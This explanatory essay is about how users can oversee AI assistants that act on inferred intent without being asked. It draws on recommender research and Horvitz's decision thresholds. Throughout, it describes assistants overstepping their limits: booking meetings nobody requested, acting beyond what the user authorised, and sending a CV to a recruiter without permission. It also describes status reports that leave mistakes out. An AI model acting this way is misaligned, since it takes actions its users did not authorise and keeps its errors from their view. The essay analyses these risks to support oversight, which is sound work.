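# Overseeing AI assistants that act on inferred intent without being asked

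## What an unrequested action is and what overseeing one involves

A proactive assistant is an AI system that decides when to offer help or act, without waiting for a request. Suppose Maria has given one access to her email and calendar. On Monday a former colleague, Dana, writes that it would be good to catch up about a contract before the end of the month. Maria reads the message and puts her phone away. The assistant reads it too, infers that she wants a meeting, finds a free hour on Thursday and sends Dana an invitation.

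The booking may be right, or it may be wrong for reasons only Maria knows. She may have meant to leave the message unanswered or to talk to her lawyer first. The assistant worked from inferred intent, an estimate of what a user wants based on behaviour and context rather than an instruction. It then took an unrequested action, a step that changes something outside the assistant and that no current request or preset rule called for. Anyone who designs or judges such a product has to ask whether Maria can still find and fix the booking if the estimate was wrong.

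### When an action counts as unrequested

Whether an action is unrequested depends on what the user did request, so a definition has to compare the two. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the research field, build theirs on that comparison. Their baseline is the task specification, meaning whatever the user's current request or a preset automation rule lays down. An intervention is proactive, relative to that baseline, if it meets four conditions:

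- The system introduces something the specification did not entail. This can be an opportunity to help, a moment to step in, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to act on the outside world.
- The system had a real alternative, such as staying silent or simply completing the task as specified.
- It selected the action from its estimates of the user's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
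- Its objective includes a benefit that the user would endorse, or a benefit to a shared task.

Maria's booking meets all four conditions. A reminder she set for four o'clock does not meet them all, even though the phone starts the interaction, because she chose both the time and the message. Completing a requested task does not meet them all either. If Maria had typed "find an hour with Dana this week and invite her", choosing Thursday and wording the invitation would be details of carrying out her request, however much planning they took. Tang and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate matter, since one system may volunteer advice without changing anything, while another may complete an explicit request from start to finish with no human involved.

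Much ordinary use falls between these cases. If Maria had written "sort out the contract business with Dana", booking a meeting would be one reasonable reading among several, but it would add a commitment she never mentioned. Tang and colleagues accept that an agent can be proactive when it weighs carrying out a vague request against asking what the user meant. An assistant can therefore take unrequested actions during a requested task as well as when no one has asked it for anything.

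An action can also be permitted without being requested. Maria may have ticked a box at set-up that lets the assistant book any meeting under an hour. This is standing permission, which is consent given once for a class of future actions. It covers Thursday's booking, but Maria still didn't request that booking, and it can still be wrong. If she had ruled out bookings with people outside her company, the same booking would be overreach, which means going beyond what the user authorised while trying to serve the user's goal.

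The fourth condition, that the user's benefit plays some part in the system's objective, is more useful for surveying helpful systems than for overseeing them. An assistant might book Maria's lunch at a particular restaurant because its maker earns a commission there. If her benefit plays no part in the assistant's objective, the definition excludes the booking, although Maria has more reason to want to know about it than about a well-meant mistake. She also cannot observe the objective. The first two conditions, that the system added something and that it could have refrained, matter most for oversight.

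### Silent, ask, assist, act

Tang and colleagues sort what a proactive system can do at any moment into four modes. Dana's email allows for all of them.

| Mode | What the system does | With Dana's email |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing visible; it keeps observing | Waits to see whether Maria replies |
| Ask | Seeks a goal, a preference, evidence or authorisation | "Would you like to meet Dana this month?" |
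| Assist | Offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject | Leaves a draft reply that proposes Thursday |
| Act | Uses tools, commits resources or changes something outside itself | Sends Dana the invitation |

Silence belongs on the list because choosing to wait has value. A system that waits until Tuesday may learn that Maria has answered Dana herself, and it can still step in later if she hasn't.

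The other modes differ in their benefits and risks, and Tang and colleagues reject the idea that they form a scale from timid to bold. A question takes up attention. A suggestion leaves the decision with the user but can steer the choice and encourage overreliance. Action saves effort but raises problems of permission, rollback and accountability. In Tang and colleagues' formal model, an action has three components: the mode, the content (which question, which draft, which booking) and the delivery, which covers the channel, the form and the explanation. Maria's chances of catching a mistake depend heavily on the delivery. The same invitation to Dana could come with a message that cites Monday's email, or with only a new grey block on Thursday afternoon.

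Errors in the four modes also differ in how easily Maria can notice them. A pointless question annoys her at once, and a bad draft sits in her drafts folder and harms nobody until she sends it. But a wrong action can take effect without her seeing anything, and she can also miss the error when the assistant fails to mention a deadline she trusted it to catch.

### The assistants on sale in late 2026

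By December 2026 three large companies had brought assistants of this kind to the public. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Much of its work starts from a request. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) explains that a user asks for, say, an email or a good price on a purchase, and Muse makes a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it. It can order groceries or telephone customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, described in its *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot works from a separate cloud computer, with its own browser and plugins for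 over 4,000 apps, and can suggest or complete the next steps in ongoing work. On 21 October Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, by waitlist, to paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an assistant that sends a short brief each morning on the most important items across the user's apps, then watches those apps through the day and messages the user only when something needs attention. Duet also takes on tasks that the user hands over, and Anthropic promises that it checks with users before acting on their behalf.

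Most of what the companies advertise as proactive falls under asking and assisting. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December), a television that the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. The dot notices the new price and checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, but these steps only gather information. It starts a refund request with the shop only after the user approves.

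Dots can go further than that. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users set up a dot by giving it a goal, connecting the apps it needs and defining "what it can do on its own". Within those limits, a dot can act first and report afterwards, which makes Maria's booking possible (a later section compares the products' permission rules). The number of people who can set such limits is growing quickly. At launch, OpenAI offered dots to eligible subscribers on its Pro and Business Premium plans and left them off by default for Enterprise customers. Within nine weeks, it had extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise. Anthropic has moved more slowly with Duet, and its *Release notes* (2026) list no expansion of access up to 12 November.

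### Clippy, and an argument from 1997

Software offered unrequested help long before language models existed. Microsoft shipped Office 97 with the Office Assistant, an animated paperclip better known as Clippy. When someone began typing a letter, Clippy appeared and offered to help with it. Many users loathed it. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007. Clippy's typical mistake was the false trigger, an intervention when the user didn't need one. These mistakes were annoying but easy to notice, and the letter didn't change unless the user accepted the offer.

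Also in 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated at two user interface conferences whether software should take the initiative at all. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users move or change objects on the screen in small, quick, reversible steps and see the results at once. He argued that people who work this way can predict what the computer will do and remain responsible for the outcome. Maes defended interface agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests, keep running while the user does something else, and act on their own initiative. She argued that computing had become too large and changeable for one person to handle every item by hand, so people would have to delegate. She did not want agents to replace direct manipulation, and she agreed that users who delegate a task must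 not feel they have lost control.

Developments since 1997 have supported Maes on scale. Anthropic aims Duet at people "with more on their plates than they can track", which is nearly the argument Maes made that year. But Shneiderman's description of direct manipulation is still a good list of what people give up when they delegate. When Maria drags a meeting to Thursday herself, she knows that it moved and why, and she can drag it back. Direct manipulation provides this oversight automatically, whereas the designer of a proactive assistant has to build in each part separately.

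### Noticing, understanding and correcting

To oversee an unrequested action, a user has to notice that something happened, understand why, and correct it in time if it was wrong.

A person can have access to information about an action without noticing it. The invitation to Dana is in Maria's calendar and sent mail as soon as it goes out, but she may not look at either before Thursday.

To understand an unrequested action, Maria first needs to know who took it. A meeting that appears in her calendar could come from Dana, an office assistant, or a tap on her own phone that she has forgotten. Once she knows that the software made it, she needs to know what triggered it (Monday's email) and what the software inferred (that a polite phrase expressed a wish to meet). Without this information she can delete the event, but she has little basis for judging whether she should, and she cannot correct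 the inference, so the next polite email may lead to another booking.

An action has to be corrected within what can be called its reversal window, the time during which it can still be undone without too much trouble or expense. Maria can withdraw the invitation with a one-line apology on Monday evening, but by Wednesday Dana may have bought a train ticket. The calendar software will delete the event on either day, so a working delete button is little evidence that the window is still open.

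Each step depends on the one before it, and the losses multiply:

share of wrong actions corrected = (share noticed) × (share of those understood) × (share of those corrected in time)

Suppose, for illustration, that users notice 60% of wrong actions, understand 80% of the ones they notice, and correct 70% of those in time. They then correct about 34% of all wrong actions. A perfect undo function would raise the last figure to 100% but the total only to 48%, because it doesn't help with actions that users never notice or don't understand. Perfect noticing, with the other two figures unchanged, would raise the total to 56%. Real products will have different figures, and a designer needs to know them before deciding where to spend effort.

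### What goes missing with the request

A request makes the result much easier to judge, though people may not notice this. Someone who asks for a table for four at eight o'clock can check the confirmation against that request and see that a table for two is wrong. Maria made no request for Thursday's meeting, so she has to work out what she would have wanted, with the assistant's answer already in front of her. This makes it easy to approve a plausible booking, even one she would never have made herself.

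A request also gives the user an occasion to check what the AI did, because they come back for the result. After trying a dot at work for a few days, Hoeijmakers (2026) observes in *ChatGPT Dots* that most interactions with AI still begin with a question or an instruction, and that the user decides when to return to the conversation. Users won't come back for a result they didn't ask for, so the product has to prompt them to look. Duet's morning brief can do this, and so can the text messages that dots have been sending to some American subscribers since 28 October.

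Such messages can leave out mistakes because the assistant selects what goes into them. OpenAI promises texts with updates that "may be relevant", and Anthropic promises messages only when something needs the user's attention. If the system has misread Dana's email as a request for a routine meeting, it will probably also consider the booking too routine to mention, so the same misjudgement causes the wrong action and keeps it out of the report. Asking before acting avoids this, provided the system recognises that it must ask about the step. A complete record of actions, kept regardless of what the model considers important, would also avoid it, but only for users who read it.

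In the worst case Maria does not know that anything happened. She may find out when Dana turns up on Thursday. Researchers who study airline cockpits call this automation surprise, the moment an operator finds an automated system doing something unexpected. If the unrequested action was to decline an invitation or archive a message, she may never find out. Her not knowing also affects what the assistant learns. Tang and colleagues list rejection, correction, undoing and being ignored among the signals from which a proactive system updates its estimates, and they warn against treating acceptance as a reward to maximise. But Maria may not respond to a booking either because she was content with it or because she never saw it, and a system that treats no response as consent will grow more confident in a mistake.

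## Inferring what a user wants from behaviour, and how often it goes wrong

Maria never told her assistant that she wanted to meet Dana. The assistant had an email, her calendar, and a record of how she had handled similar messages, and it knew that she had read this one and put her phone away. Recommender systems, the software that picks posts, videos and advertisements, have used this kind of evidence for years. Researchers have also asked many users whether the guesses were right, so recommenders are the best-documented case of inferring wants from behaviour.

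### From clicks to an estimate

Twitter's users (the company is now X) write about 400 million posts a day, and each reads a few hundred at most, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform wants to keep people entertained, but that goal is too vague to settle whether Maria should see one particular post. So the software predicts something it can later check, namely whether she will react to the post. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe. They included retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The algorithm then combines the predictions, roughly like this:

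score of a post = (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a like × chance of a like) + …

The weight a system gives each behaviour matters a great deal. X's feed algorithm counts a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Purchases and viewing time can also enter a score. Such scoring assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference.

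It is harder to judge what users want when they don't respond. NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*, which covers experiments by Sabir, Lafontaine and Das, reports that Facebook treated merely scrolling through a page as a sign of interest in its subject. A newer system took inaction as a sign of the opposite, suggesting that a user who had not answered an email from the neighbourhood network Nextdoor might not be interested in it. Both readings are plausible, and the lack of a response doesn't by itself show which is right.

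That newer system is the general user model that Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues describe in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). It replaces the score with written propositions about the user. A language model writes these from emails or screenshots, and gives each one a confidence and an estimate of how fast it will go stale. If it sees a wedding invitation on the screen, it might conclude that the user is invited to a wedding (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). When something new appears, the system retrieves related propositions and rewrites them, raising or lowering their confidence. Gumbo, an assistant built on this model, found the first author a place to rent a suit within his budget without being asked.

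### Four ways to get it wrong

The behaviour may belong to someone else or to another context. Maria's nephew watches cartoons on her account, or she buys a fishing rod for her father, and the system concludes that she likes cartoons and fishing. Sabir gives the example of a person who posts about how much they dislike green cheese and then gets advertisements for it, because the software registered the subject but not the sentiment. Language models make similar mistakes. One participant in the study by Shaikh and colleagues found that the model had used a phishing email to infer, with fairly high confidence, something the participant was interested in.

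An assistant can also act on a want that was real but has lapsed. Gumbo sometimes suggested tasks that its users had already finished. Stored profiles make this worse if nothing is removed from them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave language models three facts about an invented person and let them update a profile over eight simulated conversations. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended up with more than 120 inferred attributes. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest dropped only 0.4% to 5% of them between rounds. This was a pilot with two invented people, and the growth is unsurprising because the instructions told the models to keep earlier attributes. But two smaller models given the same instructions discarded 70% to 82% each round. Designers therefore have to set expiry rules, because they cannot assume that a model will discard old attributes at a sensible rate.

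A system can also read behaviour correctly and still misjudge what the person wants, because people do things they would rather not do. For example, Maria answers work email at midnight but wishes she didn't. An assistant that learns from her habits will conclude that midnight is a good time for work and may start booking calls then.

Finally, the estimate can be right and the action still unwelcome. The general user model inferred that one participant was unhappy at work, and the participant confirmed it. If an assistant had sent that person's CV to a recruiter, the inference would have been correct but the results could have been disastrous. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversation histories. Participants reacted with more curiosity than distress, but most found at least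 one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these were wrong or distorted, while others were accurate but the participant wanted them hidden or thought the system should not have that information. Participants also minded far more about advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than about the company that ran the chatbot using them.

These errors need different fixes. Separate profiles help with the shared account, and expiry dates help with the finished task. Better prediction would not fix the CV error, because the prediction was already correct and the assistant lacked permission to act on it. The midnight emails are harder to fix. The natural response to a wrong estimate is to collect more behavioural data, but here more data can increase the system's confidence in the wrong estimate.

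### Why more behaviour may not help

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips to illustrate the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. A party guest eats nearly all the chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right, but the host would see the same nearly empty bowl.

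Their formal model describes a user going through a stream of posts or videos. To rule out greed as an explanation, they assume the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy. The user has an impulsive side, which they call system 1, and a reflective side, system 2, whose preferences they take to be the user's real ones.

1. Each item that the reflective side wants gives it an average value *v*. Time spent elsewhere would have been worth *W*, so the net gain per item is *v* − *W*.
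2. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. It therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.
3. Each item also hooks the impulsive side with probability *p*, which the model calls moreishness. A hooked user takes the next item without stopping to decide.
4. When the reflective side has had enough, the user may still be hooked. The session then drags on for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back.

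Adding these up gives two quantities:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The platform can measure the session length but not the benefit. If the reflective side expects a negative benefit, it stays away. We can now compare two feeds using invented numbers, with *v* = 4 and *W* = 1 for both.

| Feed | Items the user wants | Further items while hooked | Session length | Net benefit |
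|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 |
| Chips (*q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.8) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 |

The average session is six items in both cases, but the benefit differs by a factor of seven. In this model, the length of a session is the sum of two random waiting times, and swapping *p* and *q* only swaps their order. Each session length is therefore exactly as common with the chips as with the salad, so nobody could distinguish the two feeds by session length, even with a billion logged sessions.

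Optimising on such data can harm users. Suppose the platform keeps making the chips feed more moreish. Sessions grow from six items towards eight, which looks like success, but the user's benefit falls from two to zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

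Their result covers behaviour within a session, and other kinds of evidence can separate the two feeds. The platform can ask people whether they were happy with the time they spent, count how many come back, or suggest a break and see who leaves. Return rates help because a feed of moreish, low-value content drives some users away even as it holds on to the rest. Engagement is also a decent guide where little of the content is moreish and most items have similar value. A designer can therefore still learn from behaviour, but needs some evidence from outside that behaviour before trusting it.

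For oversight, the reflective side is the right one to favour, because Maria will be reflecting when she reviews what her assistant did last week, and she will want to cancel the midnight calls. Whether the reflective side is the real person is open to dispute. The guest may love chips and merely think they ought not to eat them. Milli and colleagues point out that economists have often preferred revealed preferences because what people say may fail to predict what they do.

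### What users said about their feeds

Kleinberg's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how far behaviour and wishes diverge in practice. Milli and colleagues measured this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

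Judged by users' stated wishes, the ranking algorithm did slightly better than simple recency across all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues also found that the algorithm favoured tweets expressing anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than without it, even though it matched their stated wishes less well for political tweets.

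The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit recorded each timeline at a single moment. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, the timeline became less angry and less partisan. But this was mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which is a drawback of following people's stated wishes.

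Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in September and October 2024, using people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's promotion of posts from those accounts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15. A replication found the mismatch again among Democrats, but a very slight match among Republicans.

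Replies may be part of the reason. The posts that participants liked or reposted tended to fit their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people reply to posts that annoy them. An algorithm that gives replies a heavy weight would then treat arguing as a sign of enjoyment and show people more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test, but an assistant's designer can still use the distinction between engaging with something and wanting more of it. Maria's long, prompt answers to a difficult client are strong evidence that he gets her attention, but very weak evidence that she wants more meetings with him.

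### How accurate were Facebook's guesses?

Advertising platforms compile lists of each user's supposed interests, and several let users see their own. Researchers can therefore test accuracy more directly by showing people their lists and asking whether they are right.

In *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), Pew Research Center had a representative sample of American Facebook users (963 people, according to Engadget, 2019) look up how the site had categorised them. According to Research Live (2019), only 13% found the categories very accurate, while 46% found them somewhat accurate, 22% not very accurate and 5% not at all accurate.

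Pew's participants judged their lists as a whole, so they could rate a list well for a few good guesses despite many bad ones. Researchers who asked about individual interests got less favourable answers. In *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues collected the profiles that Google, Facebook and two data companies held on 220 people in the United States and Pakistan. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per user, compared with 42 for Google. Participants each rated 20 randomly chosen interests and were strongly interested in only 27% of them. Sabir and his co-authors (2022) used a looser standard, asking 146 users which of the interests Facebook listed did not interest them at all, and users picked 29%. The researchers also controlled all activity on 14 test accounts, where 33% of the inferred interests were wrong or irrelevant, according to NC State.

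Facebook's broad assignment of interests explains some of these errors. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) found that Facebook had linked 81% of respondents to rock music, well above the share who reported liking it. By contrast, *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) cites a long-running measurement study that found Google's inferred interests to be accurate and often updated.

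The disagreement shrinks once we consider what the inference is for. If around 30% of inferred interests are plainly wrong and people feel strongly about around 27%, much of the rest is lukewarm, though the two figures come from different samples and can't simply be added. A lukewarm interest in cycling is enough reason to show someone a bicycle advertisement but a poor reason to buy them a bicycle. An assistant that acts on inferred interests needs to meet the stricter standard, and by that standard the advertising profiles were mostly wrong.

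### Language models can read the reasons

All these systems worked largely from traces such as clicks and page visits. A language model can use the text itself to identify the post about green cheese as a complaint, and to find that the order for the fishing rod includes a birthday card to Maria's father. If Maria tells her sister that she has to stop answering email at night, the model has, without a survey, a statement of what she wants on reflection, which Kleinberg's platform lacked. This is a serious objection to the pessimistic conclusions of the recommender studies.

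Users can also correct an inference once a system states it. In the online studies for *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants made 20 choices between pairs of films or moral dilemmas. After each choice, the model stated what it had inferred, for instance that the participant values adherence to tradition, and the participant could affirm or remove the inference. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT's memory stores both what users ask it to remember and what it picks out by itself.

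But people write most of their messages for someone else. When Maria tells Dana "We must catch up soon", she may mean it or may just be polite, so her words are no more reliable here than her clicks. People also misjudge what they want when asked directly. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) documents this for a task close to an assistant's work. Participants looked at pairs of email scenarios and picked the one they would rather have AI draft. Some reasons also never appear on screen. One participant told Shaikh and colleagues that the emails in the account under study were "not representative of my life".

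In the same study, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails into the general user model and judged whether a sample of its propositions were true. They accepted 76%. Five more people let the system watch their screens for five days and accepted 79%. The model's confidence scores were also informative. In the email test, participants accepted every proposition to which the model had given its highest score, and the scores that were off were mostly too low. The participants were few and came largely from a university or the researchers' acquaintances. The email test ran on Llama 3.3, an old model, and current models would probably do better.

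An assistant needs more than a true proposition about the user before it acts, however. Many of the propositions inferred with high confidence were plain facts, such as where someone worked. The guesses an assistant would act on, such as that someone needs a suit, tend to be uncertain. The assistant also needs some idea of what should happen next, and here the results are much weaker. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, and trained a model to predict what each person would do next. An AI judge scored how well each prediction matched what the person did, from 0 to 1. Of all the predictions, 17% scored at least 0.5, compared with 26% of those in which the model was highly confident.

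That score is impressive given that a person might do thousands of things next, and the model beat the best alternative by 39%, but it is far too low to act on. Even a perfect score would lead to the same problem as Maria's midnight emails, because people don't always want an assistant to do what they are about to do themselves.

### Most moments call for nothing

Even if someone solved all of these problems and built a good detector of moments when a user needs help, most of its detections would still be false alarms, simply because such moments are rare.

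Suppose the assistant could step in at 200 moments in Maria's day, and she has a real need at 4 of them. The detector catches 90% of real needs (its sensitivity) and does not trigger at 95% of the other moments (its specificity).

- True triggers: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 a day
- False triggers: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 a day
- Share of triggers that are right: 3.6 / (3.6 + 9.8) = 27%

So nearly three out of four interventions are false triggers, even though the detector has 95% specificity. The assumed figures are generous. In *GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark built on screen recordings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54 out of 100 at detecting whether a user needed help, and 78 when it also had a description of the user's behaviour and intent. The next section discusses such benchmarks.

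In the same calculation, raising specificity improves the share of correct triggers far more than catching more needs does. Catching every real need would lift that share only from 27% to 29%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would lift it to 65% and cut false triggers to about two a day. A team that wants a trustworthy assistant should therefore put most of its effort into teaching the system when to do nothing, and should ask any vendor for the number of false triggers per day before asking what share of needs the product catches.

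### A bad recommendation can be ignored

A recommender can be wrong this often and still be useful. If three in four posts don't interest Maria, she loses a second scrolling past each one, and each skip gives the platform more information about her preferences. Companies have made a great deal of money from feeds and advertising profiles that are wrong more often than anyone would accept from a human assistant.

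When an assistant acts on a wrong inference, the mistake has already happened by the time Maria could ignore it, because Dana has the invitation. Ignoring it then leaves the error in place and may reinforce it, since other people will reasonably assume that Maria meant what her assistant sent. The recommender studies are therefore a good guide to how often inferences go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how much those errors matter when an assistant acts on them.

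The 9.8 false triggers a day would be small annoyances if the assistant only showed suggestions on a screen, but if it completed the actions, Maria would have about ten changes to her affairs to find and reverse each day. At the illustrative rates given earlier for noticing, understanding and correcting in time, she would correct about three of them and six or seven would remain.

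## Choosing between silence, a question, a suggestion and an action

An uncertain guess about what Maria wants does no harm until the assistant does something with it. The assistant can keep the guess to itself, ask her, prepare a draft or go ahead. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned this into a rule that researchers still build on.

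Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program much like Maria's assistant. Whenever someone opened an email in Outlook, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

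### When acting beats doing nothing

Horvitz starts from four possible outcomes: the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either takes it or doesn't. Only two differences between these outcomes matter. Let *B* be how much better off the user is when the system takes a wanted action than when it fails to. Let *C* be how much worse off the user is when the system takes an unwanted action than when it leaves things alone. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

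expected gain from acting = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *pB* + *pC* is greater than *C*, so the system should act only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%.

Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more by going without wanted help, so *B* grows and the threshold falls. Some interruptions do harm even when the help is welcome. If *I* is that harm, the condition becomes *p* > (*C* + *I*) / (*B* + *C*). When the interruption does more harm than the help does good, the threshold passes 100%, and the system should stay silent however sure it is that the user wants help.

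LookOut could be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, because its typical mistake was opening a calendar window that the user had to close and nobody else saw. An assistant that sends invitations can use the same formula, but with a far larger *C*.

### How noticing changes the threshold

For an unrequested action, *C* depends on whether the user catches the mistake. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A wanted booking saves Maria 2 units of trouble. A wrong booking costs her 10 if she notices it in time to apologise and cancel, and 200 if she doesn't and Dana makes the trip for nothing. If she notices 90% of wrong bookings, the average loss is

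*C* = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29

and the threshold is 29 / (2 + 29), or 93.5%. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Wrong bookings noticed | Average loss *C* | Threshold for acting | Right bookings needed to pay for one wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 83.3% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 | 93.5% | 14.5 |
| 40% | 124 | 98.4% | 62 |

The model is equally good at guessing in all three rows. A product that shows users what the model did should therefore give it more freedom than one that doesn't, even if both use the same model. A team that wants its assistant to act more often can improve the predictions or make mistakes easier to spot.

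An assistant that learns from complaints will misjudge when to act. Suppose 90% of its bookings are right and Maria notices 40% of the wrong ones. She complains about 4 bookings in 100, and loses 10 units on each of those. Judged by her complaints, 96% of the bookings are right, which is above the 83.3% threshold for acting, so the assistant keeps booking and expects her to gain about 1.5 units each time. In fact she loses an average of 10.6 units per booking, because the mistakes she never reports do her much more harm than the ones she does.

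### Adding a question and a draft

A question takes Maria's attention but prevents the unwanted action. Suppose she answers correctly, and let *q* be the burden of reading and answering. Asking is then worth *pB* − *q*. It is better than silence when *p* is above *q* / *B*, and acting is better than asking only when *p* is above 1 − *q* / *C*. Horvitz finds the same pattern of two thresholds by plotting the expected values as lines and seeing where they cross.

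If the penalty for asking a question is 0.5 and Maria notices 90% of wrong bookings, the assistant should ask once it is 25% sure and act without asking only above 98.3%. Without the option of asking, the threshold for acting was 93.5%. The simple formula compares acting only with doing nothing, so it sets the threshold too low for any assistant that can ask.

The same calculation can include a draft. Suppose a wanted draft is worth 1.2, because Maria still has to read and send it, and an unwanted one is worth −0.2. The expected values are as follows, with the best option in each row in bold.

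| Probability that Maria wants the meeting | Silence | Draft | Question | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0** | −0.06 | −0.30 | −25.9 |
| 30% | 0 | **0.22** | 0.10 | −19.7 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.06 | **1.30** | −1.1 |
| 99% | 0 | 1.19 | 1.48 | **1.69** |

If Maria noticed only 40% of wrong bookings, the last figure in the bottom row would drop from 1.69 to 0.74, and asking would be best even at 99%.

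Tang and colleagues generalise this to any number of options. At each probability the system picks the option with the highest expected value, so some options may never be chosen. They add that a question yields useful information only if some answer would change what the system does next. They also point out that silence on Monday is worth more than the zero in the table, because the assistant can wait until Tuesday to see whether Maria answers Dana herself.

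Horvitz's approach was to do less but do it correctly. When his scheduling assistant, LookOut, could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. It also learned how long to wait before offering help. People wanted more time to read longer messages before they accepted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer when a message was long.

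### Models offer help too readily

The rule works well only if the probability put into it is accurate, and tests of language models have mostly found that they intervene too often. The usual starting point is ProactiveBench, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built in *Proactive Agent* from recordings of people's keyboard, mouse, clipboard and browser activity. Its test set has 233 events from coding, writing and daily life. After each event, the model being tested could propose a task or say nothing. A second model, trained on human judgements, then judged whether the user would have accepted. It agreed with the human majority in about 92% of 120 test cases.

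GPT-4o had a recall of 98%, so it missed few needs, but the judge rejected 52% of its offers and 65% of those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In one recording, the user only double-clicked a code editor's icon, and GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide. Even the best model that Lu and colleagues trained for the task made unwanted offers 50% of the time. Models also stayed silent when users needed help. Claude 3 Sonnet had a recall of only 27%, and GPT-4o offered nothing while a developer who was adding a payment system searched for a tutorial on authentication.

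These models date from 2024. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to fix the problem with a cost rule like Horvitz's, but with two probabilities in place of one. Their system estimates whether the user needs help and, separately, whether the user would accept an offer. The two can differ, because people often accept suggestions that are useful but badly timed. PRISM makes an offer only if

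chance of acceptance ≥ *F* / (*F* + chance of need × *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missed help. If missing help is twice as bad as a false alarm, a 90% chance of need brings the required chance of acceptance down to 36%, while a 10% chance of need pushes it up to 83%. When the estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, the system runs a second, slower round of reasoning. This happened in about 11% of cases.

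On ProactiveBench, 23% of PRISM's offers were unwanted. When Fu and colleagues used only the estimate of acceptance, the figure rose to 62.5%. With only the estimate of need, it was 29%, so estimating need reduced unwanted offers much more than estimating acceptance did. Products that train their assistants on how often users tap "yes" therefore risk making many unwanted offers.

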